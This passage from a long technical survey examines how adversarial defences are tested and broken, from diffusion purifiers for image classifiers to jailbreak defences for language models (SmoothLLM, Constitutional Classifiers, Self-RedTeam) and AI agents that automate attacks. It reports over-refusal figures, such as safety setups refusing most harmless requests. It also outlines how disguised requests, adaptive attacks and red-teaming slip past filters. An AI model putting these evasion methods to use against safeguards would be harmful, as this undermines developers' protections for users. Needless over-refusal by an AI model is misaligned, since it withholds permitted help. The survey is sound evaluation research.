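### Smooth changes and a perceptual limit

With voting, DiffPure keeps nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 because the noise hides changes that vary from pixel to pixel. The noise hides smooth changes much less well. Noise of 43 levels hides a shift of eight levels in a single pixel. But if 100 neighbouring pixels all shift by eight levels, their average also shifts by eight, while the noise in that average falls to about 4.3 levels.

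Kassis and colleagues built an attack on this principle, which they adapted from a method for removing watermarks from images. It adds a change δ to the image and passes the result through a series of smoothing filters F. Each pixel has its own filter, whose weights θ the attack learns:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\;\ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)+c\cdot\max\Big(\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\;0\Big)$$

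The first term is low when the defence gives the purified image a wrong label. The second term uses LPIPS, which measures how different two images look using a neural network. This term is zero while the difference stays below 0.05 and penalizes anything above it. The attack discards any final result above that limit.

This attack left DiffPure with 2.73% accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% on WideResNet-70-16 when predictions were decided by majority vote over 128 purified copies. On ImageNet, with votes over eight copies, accuracy fell to 0% on all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained classifier after DiffPure did not help either, with accuracy of 0.78% on CIFAR-10.

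These results don't refute a claim about 8/255, because the low-frequency attack has no ℓ∞ limit. Some of its changes may be far larger than eight levels, and whether they are invisible depends on an LPIPS threshold from earlier work on watermarks and deepfakes. The 3% is therefore not comparable to the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network, which was tested under a different threat model. But Nie and colleagues had presented DiffPure as a defence against unseen kinds of attack, and the attack is fair evidence against that broader claim, since they also tested DiffPure on StAdv, which has no ordinary pixel budget either.

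### MimicDiffusion's missing gradients

MimicDiffusion generates the picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so no pixel of the attacked image passes directly into the output. Its developers reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with the two WideResNets, about 20 points higher than any adversarially trained network has achieved.

The steering is the gradient of the difference between the picture and the input. To find how the input affects the output, an attacker has to differentiate that gradient again, and standard software doesn't compute these second derivatives unless the user asks for them. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original test did not include them. Without them the attack had no useful gradient, because the input affects the label only through the steering.

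With the second derivatives switched on, the two accuracies fell to 2.73% and 4.3%. Those figures use a very strict rule, which counts an image as lost if any of 128 purified copies gets a wrong label. An image that fools the defence on only 2.5% of runs would be counted as lost 96% of the time. The majority-vote figures, 25.78% and 27.73%, are more informative, but still well below the accuracy DiffPure keeps. They come from AutoAttack at the ordinary ℓ∞ budget, so the perceptual objection does not apply.

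### What purification still offers

DiffPure with a majority vote has 39.45% accuracy under attacks that reduce an undefended WideResNet-70-16 to 0%. It therefore provides some robustness at 8/255, but less than the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for adversarial training from 2017. Purifying each image ten times also takes much more computation.

Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier does not seem to combine their strengths. Nie and colleagues reported a gain from the combination when they attacked it using adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim used better gradients and found that one such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy alone, 58.24% with DiffPure, and 52.97% when DiffPure used twice as many noising steps. The classifier had learned to handle attacked images, and purification gave it blurrier ones instead.

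Purification compares better on attacks that the classifier was not trained on. Li and colleagues tested three attack budgets on CIFAR-10, including an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes. Their defence, ADBM, retrains the diffusion model on attacked images so that it learns to remove the attack along with the noise. The first row of the table shows a network adversarially trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, with about 50 million generated images.

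| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, five denoising steps | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The purifiers' figures would be lower if the test let attackers resubmit an image, but the gaps in the last two columns are wide. An operator who cannot predict the kind of attack has some reason to prefer a purifier, at least until someone repeats the test and allows attackers ten tries.

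Purifiers also do well against attackers who can only query the model. On photographs of house numbers, DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy under four attacks without access to gradients, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that DiffPure had 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack. These results call for the same caution as those for added input noise, because an attacker who repeats each query can average away some of the randomness.

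Researchers have not settled how much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) explains the defence in terms of randomness. Earlier, when Nie and colleagues denoised without fresh noise at each step, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, which they took as a sign that randomness protects the classifier.

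Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with full gradients and a larger classifier, and found 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% without. The gap shrank from 31 points to less than five. Most of the benefit of random denoising was therefore against weak attacks, which fits Liu and Wei's view that randomness misleads gradient attacks. Both versions still add noise at the start, so the comparison does not measure how much that noise contributes. Kassis and colleagues also attribute the robustness that remains under a majority vote to randomness, because a change that works on a few noise patterns does not work on most of them.

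### NADD and larger amounts of noise

Adding more noise should bury the attack deeper, if the cleaner can still recover the object. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, try to make this possible by pulling the image back towards the input during denoising, but not all the way. The pull aims at a point

$$\bar x=x+r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad r\sim\mathcal U[\kappa_{\min},\kappa_{\max}],\qquad v\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

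which lies in a random direction from the input x, at a distance between κ_min and κ_max. The aim is to end up near enough to keep the object and far enough away not to restore the attack, as GDMP's steering did. The pull weakens as the noise clears and stops before the end. NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising, and uses a newer diffusion model that needs fewer than 40 steps.

The proof for this design is much stronger for the outer distance than for the inner one. With suitable weights, the image stays within κ_max with a probability as high as the designer likes. With 38 steps, however, the proof guarantees only about a 0.5% chance that the image stays at least κ_min away, and only for a very small κ_min. Because the direction is random, the average target is still the attacked image.

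On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, two percentage points above Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier. Bunzel's 30 defended ImageNet models average 46.69% at the same budget, although Nguyen and colleagues call NADD's result a record for both adversarial training and purification. NADD is more clearly ahead on speed, taking 1.08 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's method.

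NADD's speed also makes it easier to test, because an attacker can compute full gradients through so few steps. Nguyen and colleagues computed them with 20 draws per step, using PGD and AutoAttack as Lee and Kim had. The 44.23% figure comes from AutoAttack, which had been the weaker of the two attacks against earlier purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues also conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which is a reason to expect more draws to lower the score. A test over ten runs per image, with and without a majority vote, would show whether NADD has improved on DiffPure's 12.11% and 29.69% or only on DiffPure's single-run score.

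## The three ideas in language models and agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes free text in reply to a prompt, whereas an image classifier picks a label from a fixed list. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Researchers have tried noise, abstention and adversarial games against jailbreaks, and image cleaning to protect agents, which are models that read a screen and act on it.

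### Random changes to the prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. One common kind of jailbreak adds a machine-generated string of characters to a request, and they found these strings fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut the success rate to below 1%. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, often ten, and randomly change 5% to 20% of the characters in each.
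2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have an automatic judge decide whether each reply is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random reply from the winning side.

The guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k of the added characters change. From k and the length of the prompt, a defender can calculate α, the chance that a single altered copy gets a safe reply. With N copies, the chance that the defence returns a safe reply is

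$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Voting helps only when most altered copies already defeat the attack. With ten copies, it raises the chance of defeating the attack to 99.4% if α, the chance for a single copy, is 0.8, but lowers it to 37% if α is 0.4.

Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, which assumes nothing about the classifier or the attacker's search, SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack is fragile, and an attacker can look for one that isn't. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. They propose a weaker assumption, that after k changes the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. In their worked example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are enough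 for 95% protection.

That calculation holds only if every attack fails at least 95% of the time, but the 5% is an estimated average over many attacks. The average would be the same if one attack in twenty survived every random change and the rest survived none, and no amount of voting would stop those that survived.

With more than six copies, Robey and colleagues cut the success rate of the character-string attack from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama2. Against PAIR, an attack that rewords the request in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

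The paper tested an adaptive attack. Random character changes have no gradient, so the paper attacked a smooth stand-in for the defence and used the resulting inputs against the real one. This attack was no stronger than one that ignored the defence, perhaps only because the stand-in was poor.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewordings that keep the meaning. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) tested this defence on two models with two ways of disguising a request. The defence cut the success rate of one disguise from 57% and 60% on the two models to 2% on both, but cut that of the other only from 39% to 30% on one model and from 51% to 47% on the other.

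### Refusals and filters

A language model can abstain by writing a refusal, so it needs no extra output class. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether it is meant to avoid harm or to avoid making things up. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusals, given when an answer would be harmful, from epistemic abstentions, given when the model can't answer reliably.

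Admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests are connected inside the model. Lim and colleagues used only harmless unanswerable questions to find the direction of internal activity linked to admitting ignorance in three models. When they shifted the models' activity away from it, the models failed to refuse 72% to 100% of harmful requests. A developer who edits a model to say "I don't know" less often could therefore weaken its safety by accident.

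The other way to abstain is to use a separate filter that reads the conversation and can block it, much like the detectors for images. False alarms matter just as much here, because most traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters for Anthropic's Claude models raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased compute by 23.7%.

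*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that reduced both refusals and computing. The first stage screens every exchange with a test that takes very little computing because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. It passes anything suspicious to a more accurate filter. Only this second stage can block an exchange, so the first can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic and needed less than a fortieth of the computing of the team's earlier single-stage filter.

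Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This demanding definition of success leaves room for partial jailbreaks. The choice of testers also matters. Experts outside the paid testing programme broke an intermediate version that had survived the programme by the same measure, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

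Some comparisons between versions rest on very few events. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the oldest system and two in 226,000 queries to its first replacement. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the second test, so chance could explain the difference.

### Training against a model that writes attacks

In *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, one network learned to alter images while another learned to resist. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, do the same with text, except that one language model plays both sides. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats this cycle:

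1. Take a request from a set that is half harmful and half harmless.
2. Have the model, as attacker, rewrite it.
3. Have the same model, as defender, reply without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. Have a separate judge model label the request and the reply.
5. Reward each side for what the other side loses, and update the model.

Half of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. If it refuses a harmless request, it loses points to the attacker.

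In the simplified version of the game, the attacker π_A picks prompts y_A, the defender π_D picks replies y_D, and the judge gives a score r:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb E\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. This holds because the defender can always score zero by refusing. But the result defines safety by the judge's scoring, and nothing ensures that real training reaches equilibrium. If it doesn't, the defender has trained only on the attacks its partner generated.

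The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after this training. The first test uses a fixed set of prompts. PAIR and X-Teaming adjust their prompts to the model's replies, and X-Teaming does so over a whole conversation.

| Model size | Fixed prompts | PAIR | X-Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.5% → 24.5% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
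| 7 billion | 30.3% → 17.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion | 16.9% → 8.0% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

On Llama3.1-8B, the attack success rate on the fixed prompts fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, but multi-turn attacks still succeed most of the time. PAIR and X-Teaming are general-purpose attacks that were not designed to target Self-RedTeam.

Part of the improvement comes from safety training of any kind. On a harder set of fixed prompts, attacks on the largest model succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training against a fixed collection of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. Self-play therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 37-point drop. On another set, self-play did no better than training against the fixed collection (10.6% versus 10.4%).

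Self-play did produce more varied attacks, and variety was the main argument for using learned attackers against image classifiers. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attempts, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attempts.

The same experiments show that a safety score is misleading by itself. A rival method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama3.1-8B, but the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, that share was about 95%.

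### Why robustness is hard to measure in text

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences for language models with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. The paper did not test SmoothLLM, Anthropic's filters or Self-RedTeam.

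Text has no agreed measure of distance, so it has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images. SmoothLLM's guarantee is stated in changed characters and that of *CluCERT* (2025) in changed words, but neither count tracks changes in meaning. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A jailbreaker also has no reason to stay close to any original prompt, because the attack doesn't have to look innocent to a person. Robust accuracy "within the budget" therefore has no clear meaning for text, and neither does Tramèr's result about detectors at twice the distance.

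Language models have no dependable standard attack for testing defences. PGD finds adversarial images quickly when the gradients are useful, but automated attacks on text are slower and less reliable. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selection of defences and tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A defence that withstands an automated test may therefore still fail against a skilled human attacker.

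The tester must also decide whether each attack worked. For images, the tester compares two labels, but for text the grader is usually another model, which makes mistakes and can be fooled by attacks. When Robey and colleagues changed many characters at once, the model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words. Several widely used graders counted that reply as a jailbreak, so adding noise seemed to make the defence worse. Small grading errors matter a lot when attacks rarely succeed. If attacks really succeed 0.5% of the time and a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, the measured rate is about 2.5%, five times the true rate.

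Training against a grader adds the risk that the model learns only how to score well with that grader. Liu and colleagues used the same grader for training and for several of their tests. They checked for this problem by training with a different grader, and most of the safety scores still improved.

A model behind a filter refuses many requests by itself. Published scores usually add these refusals to the filter's blocks, so even a correct total doesn't show how many came from each. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately, which is possible because the filter returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, and the model never replies. They ran one text filter in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests per test.

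| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A part of the input without the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't happen in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. It can easily happen in a test, where the plain request is in the same data file. Such a test helps the defender by giving the filter information it would never have in real use, whereas most of the broken image defences looked strong because their tests had weakened the attacker.

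The filter's share of refusals also doesn't measure how many successful attacks it prevents. The filter lowered the attack's success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it checked what the attacker had sent, compared with 38 to 59 points when it checked the plain request. In the weakest case, it blocked 28 requests but prevented only about nine successful attacks, because most of the blocked requests would have failed anyway.

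Zhang and colleagues also found that the set-up with the best safety score in one comparison refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

### Cleaning the images that an agent sees

Agents that look at screens are open to the original attack, altered images, and the size of the alteration can again be measured. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested cleaning methods on an agent that had to choose a named product from five on a simulated shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to get the agent to pick it, with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255. That is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the changes are visible, though people could still recognize the products.

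The unaware attacker knew the agent's model but not the cleaning method. The aware attacker also optimized the image through the cleaning step. The table gives the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

| Cleaning method | Pages | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
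| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The last five methods use diffusion models. DC-4 adds more noise to the regions that the agent's model responds to most, and DC-4+ also adds more to the rest. SSNI and DiffCAP set the amount of noise based on the image.

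JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their protection once the attacker knew about them, and accuracy fell below the 20% expected from random guessing. The fixed-level cleaner and both versions of DC kept much more of their protection. Lin and colleagues call the diffusion cleaners' accuracy against an aware attacker an upper bound, and their own checks support this. On 20 pages, running the attack three times as long and restarting it once lowered the fixed-level cleaner's accuracy from 95% to 80%, so the original attack had stopped too early. On ten pages, DC-4's accuracy was 70% at a budget of 8/255 and 75% at 24/255. When a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, that is a standard warning sign of a weak attack, although ten pages are too few to settle the matter. They report neither check for DC-4+, so its 80.8% is the figure that most needs retesting.

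Choosing the noise level from the image, as SSNI does, did not help. When the attacker did not know about the defence, a fixed level with the same accuracy on clean pages beat SSNI by 18.3 points. SSNI's estimator does not distinguish smooth changes to the photo from ordinary content, so SSNI adds too little noise to remove them.

Cleaning can also destroy text the agent needs to read. Diffusion cleaners usually shrink the picture to 256 by 256 pixels first. On questions about text in photographs, a version of DC-4 that did this lost 35.7 points of accuracy on clean images. Cleaning the picture at full size in overlapping tiles cut the loss to 4.0 points, but that figure depends on cleaning each picture 20 times and taking a vote.

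## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists each defence's first reported accuracy under attack, the figure from a later test, and the main fault in the first test. An asterisk marks figures that cannot be compared because they were measured under different budgets or measure different things.

| Defence | Published, re-tested | First figure | Later figure | Main fault in the first test |
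| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pruning | 2018, 2020 | 76.7%* | 0.1%* | Misleading gradients |
| PixelDefend | 2017, 2018 | 46% | 9% | Useless gradients |
| Defense-GAN | 2018, 2019 | 96.9%* | 3%* | Useless gradients |
| DiffPure, one try | 2022, 2023 | 70.64% | 46.84% | Inaccurate gradients |
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues | 2019, 2020 | 71.4%* | 0%* | Wrong objective |
| GAT, generative version | 2019, 2020 | 55% | 37% | Wrong objective |
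| DUCAT | 2024, 2026 | 58.61% | 29.52% | Wrong objective |
| Random resizing | 2017, 2018 | 32.8%* | 0.0%* | Too few random draws |
| Adv-BNN | 2018, 2019 | 37.6% | 30.3% | Too few random draws |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2019, 2020 | 50% | 32% | Too few random draws |
| Thermometer encoding | 2018, 2018 | 80% | 30% | Weak attack in training |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 2017, 2017 | 84%* | 0%* | Weak attack in training |
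| Adversarial training | 2017, 2020 | 46% | 44.04% | None found |
| Randomized smoothing | 2019, – | 49%* | 49%* | None (proof) |

The rows for the noise test and the extra class give detection rates. The row for smoothing gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Both Adv-BNN figures come from the re-test.

Among the comparable rows, the defences with a fault lost between 7 and 50 points, while adversarial training lost 2. The later test usually came within a year or two of the defence's publication. Zimmermann published his comment on Adv-BNN nine months after the defence appeared.

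Adversarial training is also the right baseline for the later figures. Thermometer encoding, GAT, ME-Net and DUCAT all ended up below plain adversarial training, and Adv-BNN level with it at that budget. The first tests had therefore failed to show that these additions were useless or harmful.

### Four faults

The fault tends to depend on the kind of defence. Defences that clean images usually had useless gradients, those with extra outputs had the wrong objective, random ones were tested with too few draws, and those that trained on attacks had trained on weak ones.

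Developers with useless gradients saw an attack fail, or judged it too expensive to run, and took this as a sign of safety. Gradients can also disappear without any unusual step in the network, as *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows. For scores z, probabilities p and true label y, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

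$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

If the scores are large enough, the computer rounds p_y to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, and the gradient becomes zero. One CIFAR-10 network of this kind kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved version of PGD that used this loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any predicted labels.

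Attacks with the wrong objective had usable gradients but optimised for something that did not defeat the defence. This fault is common in attacks on defences that can refuse an input or have extra outputs, because giving a wrong output the highest score is no longer enough for the attack to succeed. The first attack on GAT was aimed at fooling a detector that the defence would not use, and AutoAttack focused on raising DUCAT's dummy outputs.

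When testers take too few random draws, they mistake a noisy gradient for a robust network. In 2018, *Adv-BNN* described earlier noise defences as adding randomness "to hide gradient information from attackers", so hiding gradients was then a stated aim. Lucas and colleagues later argued that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They report that removing randomness makes testing easier and does not weaken a defence that is truly robust.

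Training against a weak attack leaves the network itself less robust. If the developers also test with that attack, as they did with thermometer encoding, the results are misleading.

### Nine defences from one conference and thirteen from three

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against query-only attackers. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team reported breaking six of those completely and Defense-GAN partly. The other two were adversarial training and a variant called cascade adversarial training. The variant's developers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, and the team measured 15%.

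One of the six complete breaks was invalid at the time, because the attackers had run it on a faulty implementation of random pruning. Only four of the nine papers, not including the pruning paper, had released their full source code by then. A different attack broke the correct version in 2020, so the count of six is still correct.

In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing had solved the problem. By their account, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea, and broke them all. They offered to share their attacks with the developers beforehand, and all but one team replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

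"Broke" here means that accuracy fell well below the claimed level, though not always to zero. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the underlying ideas may have merit, and that they were criticising the quality of the tests.

One of the thirteen, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, combines noise with refusal and shows why they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". It rejects an input if either of two checks fails:

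- The network's prediction must stay almost the same when random noise is added.
- A gradient attack must be able to change the label within a small number of steps, since real images usually lie fairly close to a decision boundary.

The first check rejects adversarial examples just past the boundary, and the second rejects those far past it. The developers' own adaptive attack summed four loss terms without adjusting their weights to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once.

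They also noticed that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and 32% with another, although the two success rates normally differ by a few percentage points. The PGD code omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The defence used the same code for its second check, so the error had weakened both the attack and the defence.

Their replacement needed no combined loss. For an image x, they ran PGD for 100 steps to get an adversarial example x′ far past the boundary, and then looked at the mixtures

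$$x_\alpha=\alpha\,x'+(1-\alpha)\,x$$

Reducing α from 1 towards 0 moves the image back towards the boundary. The attackers moved an image closer to the boundary if it was stable under noise but too far away, and further from it if it was close but unstable. Repeatedly halving the interval for α usually found a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the defence detected none of the attacks.

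A program that ran only standard attacks would not have found this attack. Tramèr and colleagues group their attacks under six themes, such as attacking the whole defence at once or choosing a better objective, and no theme applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences. They add an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

### Testing by program and by AI agent

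Nasr and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers have long been automatic in the sense that code written by a person finds adversarial examples far better than a person could by hand. The dispute is over who designs the attack.

AutoAttack's design is fixed, yet when Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The variety of attacks matters. On k-Winners-Take-All, one gradient attack had no effect, while the query-only attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

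AutoAttack was also run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It only partly broke two that the hand-made attacks had broken completely. On ME-Net with adversarial training, it did better than the hand-made attack, reducing accuracy to 26.3% rather than 32%, although the two teams may have tested different trained copies. AutoAttack must be modified to run on most detectors. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

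Some researchers now use AutoAttack as a substitute for adaptive attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites the advice to use adaptive attacks and presents AutoAttack as the field's response to it. This substitution is reasonable for an ordinary network, but AutoAttack would have missed the fault in DUCAT.

Two papers from 2022 automate other parts of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* uses a search to choose the combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein had picked by hand. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues check the attack instead of the defence. They alter the defended network slightly so that every image must have an adversarial example, and an attack that can't find those examples is too weak to trust.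 The original tests of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check, while the attacks that later broke the same defences passed. Developers could have run the check before publishing.

AI agents now attempt the design step too. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. Each agent had to produce 1,000 altered images within the usual budget, and a defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original level. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 published defences. Attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

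Most failures happened before the attack began. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients from 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. But the best agent also never found a way round obfuscated gradients, which Tramèr and colleagues had said no tool would be able to do.

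By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had reported that a group of agents working together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. One newer model, working alone, broke 30% of the published defences. Those models are well over a year old, so current agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed language-model attacks that beat more than 30 earlier methods, mostly by recombining those methods. The paper proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence.

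The 2020 claim that automation is impossible therefore looks too strong, though the practical advice that came with it still holds. If an agent fails to break a defence, the defence has passed one more test, but the agent may simply have failed to run the code.

### How far the record can be trusted

Selection could distort this record in both directions. Researchers who break a defence can publish the result, while those who try and fail usually don't, so published re-tests probably overstate how often defences fail. But most defences, including GanDef, the Minimax defence and Rob-GAN, never get a re-test, and their original claims stay in the literature.

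Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. After removing near-duplicates and papers without code, they had 211, and they could get only 46 of these to run with a few hours' work on each. They count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. They also note that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so breaks tend to appear in batches that illustrate a new kind of failure.

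General statements about the field therefore go beyond the evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* said in 2019 that most defence papers "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that "only a handful" of hundreds of defences had held up, but nobody has published re-tests of that many.

The ICLR 2018 set is the least prone to selection bias, because it covers every paper of its kind at one conference, whatever the outcome. But the set is small. If only half of all such defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a random set of nine would still contain seven or more that did about 9% of the time. The set also includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which its inventors did not intend as a defence.

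Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences before attacking them and reported every result, though the sample was not random. If 80% of similar defences were breakable, the chance of breaking all thirteen would be 5.5%, so the true share is probably above 80%. The pattern is similar for language models. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that tested eight defences against instructions hidden in outside content and got past all of them.

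AutoAttack's results look milder, since 36 of the 49 models lost ten points or less. Many of those models were variants of adversarial training, which tends to withstand attacks. Croce and Hein also left out defences whose developers did not reply or could not supply a model, and those may have been weaker. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of defence, and the high rates apply to methods that add something new to the network or its input.

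### Two replies from defenders

Several developers have argued that a defence is useful if it makes attacks require more resources. Athalye and colleagues reject this argument when the resource is computing time. They say a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. The cases mostly support them, because later attackers found ways to reduce the computation needed. They did this for random resizing and PixelDefend, which had both seemed to require too much computation to attack in full.

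Defending may also take more computing time than attacking. DiffPure takes about four seconds to clean an ImageNet picture, and an operator has to run it on every picture that arrives. The attacker only has to work on the pictures worth attacking, and can do so in advance.

The argument for adding noise to inputs is stronger when attackers have to pay for queries, because the noise can multiply the number of queries they need. Even then, attacks that made larger changes to the input avoided much of that increase.

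The other reply is that real attackers know less than a white-box attacker. DUCAT's developers assumed the attacker would not know which dummy class belonged to which real class. Another ICLR 2018 defence, which rebuilt images from small patches of clean ones, seemed stronger partly because the attacker could not see its random choices. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but think any convincing threat model should let the attacker know the design and training method, and send queries.

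Secrecy gave little protection in several cases, including the extra class and the local intrinsic dimensionality detector. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 22% to 100% of attempts across six commercial models, depending on the task, without being able to see inside them. They did not test the defences in the table, so this is evidence only about attackers' abilities. They concede that in many earlier scenarios an attacker could have got the same result more simply, for example with a sticker.

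In some settings, a defence works better when the attacker knows less about it. DiffPure, for example, kept far more accuracy under a query-only attack than under white-box attacks. A developer can reasonably claim robustness against query-only attackers and test for that. But most of the broken defences had claimed white-box robustness, so pointing to weaker attackers afterwards changes the claim.

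### What separates the survivors

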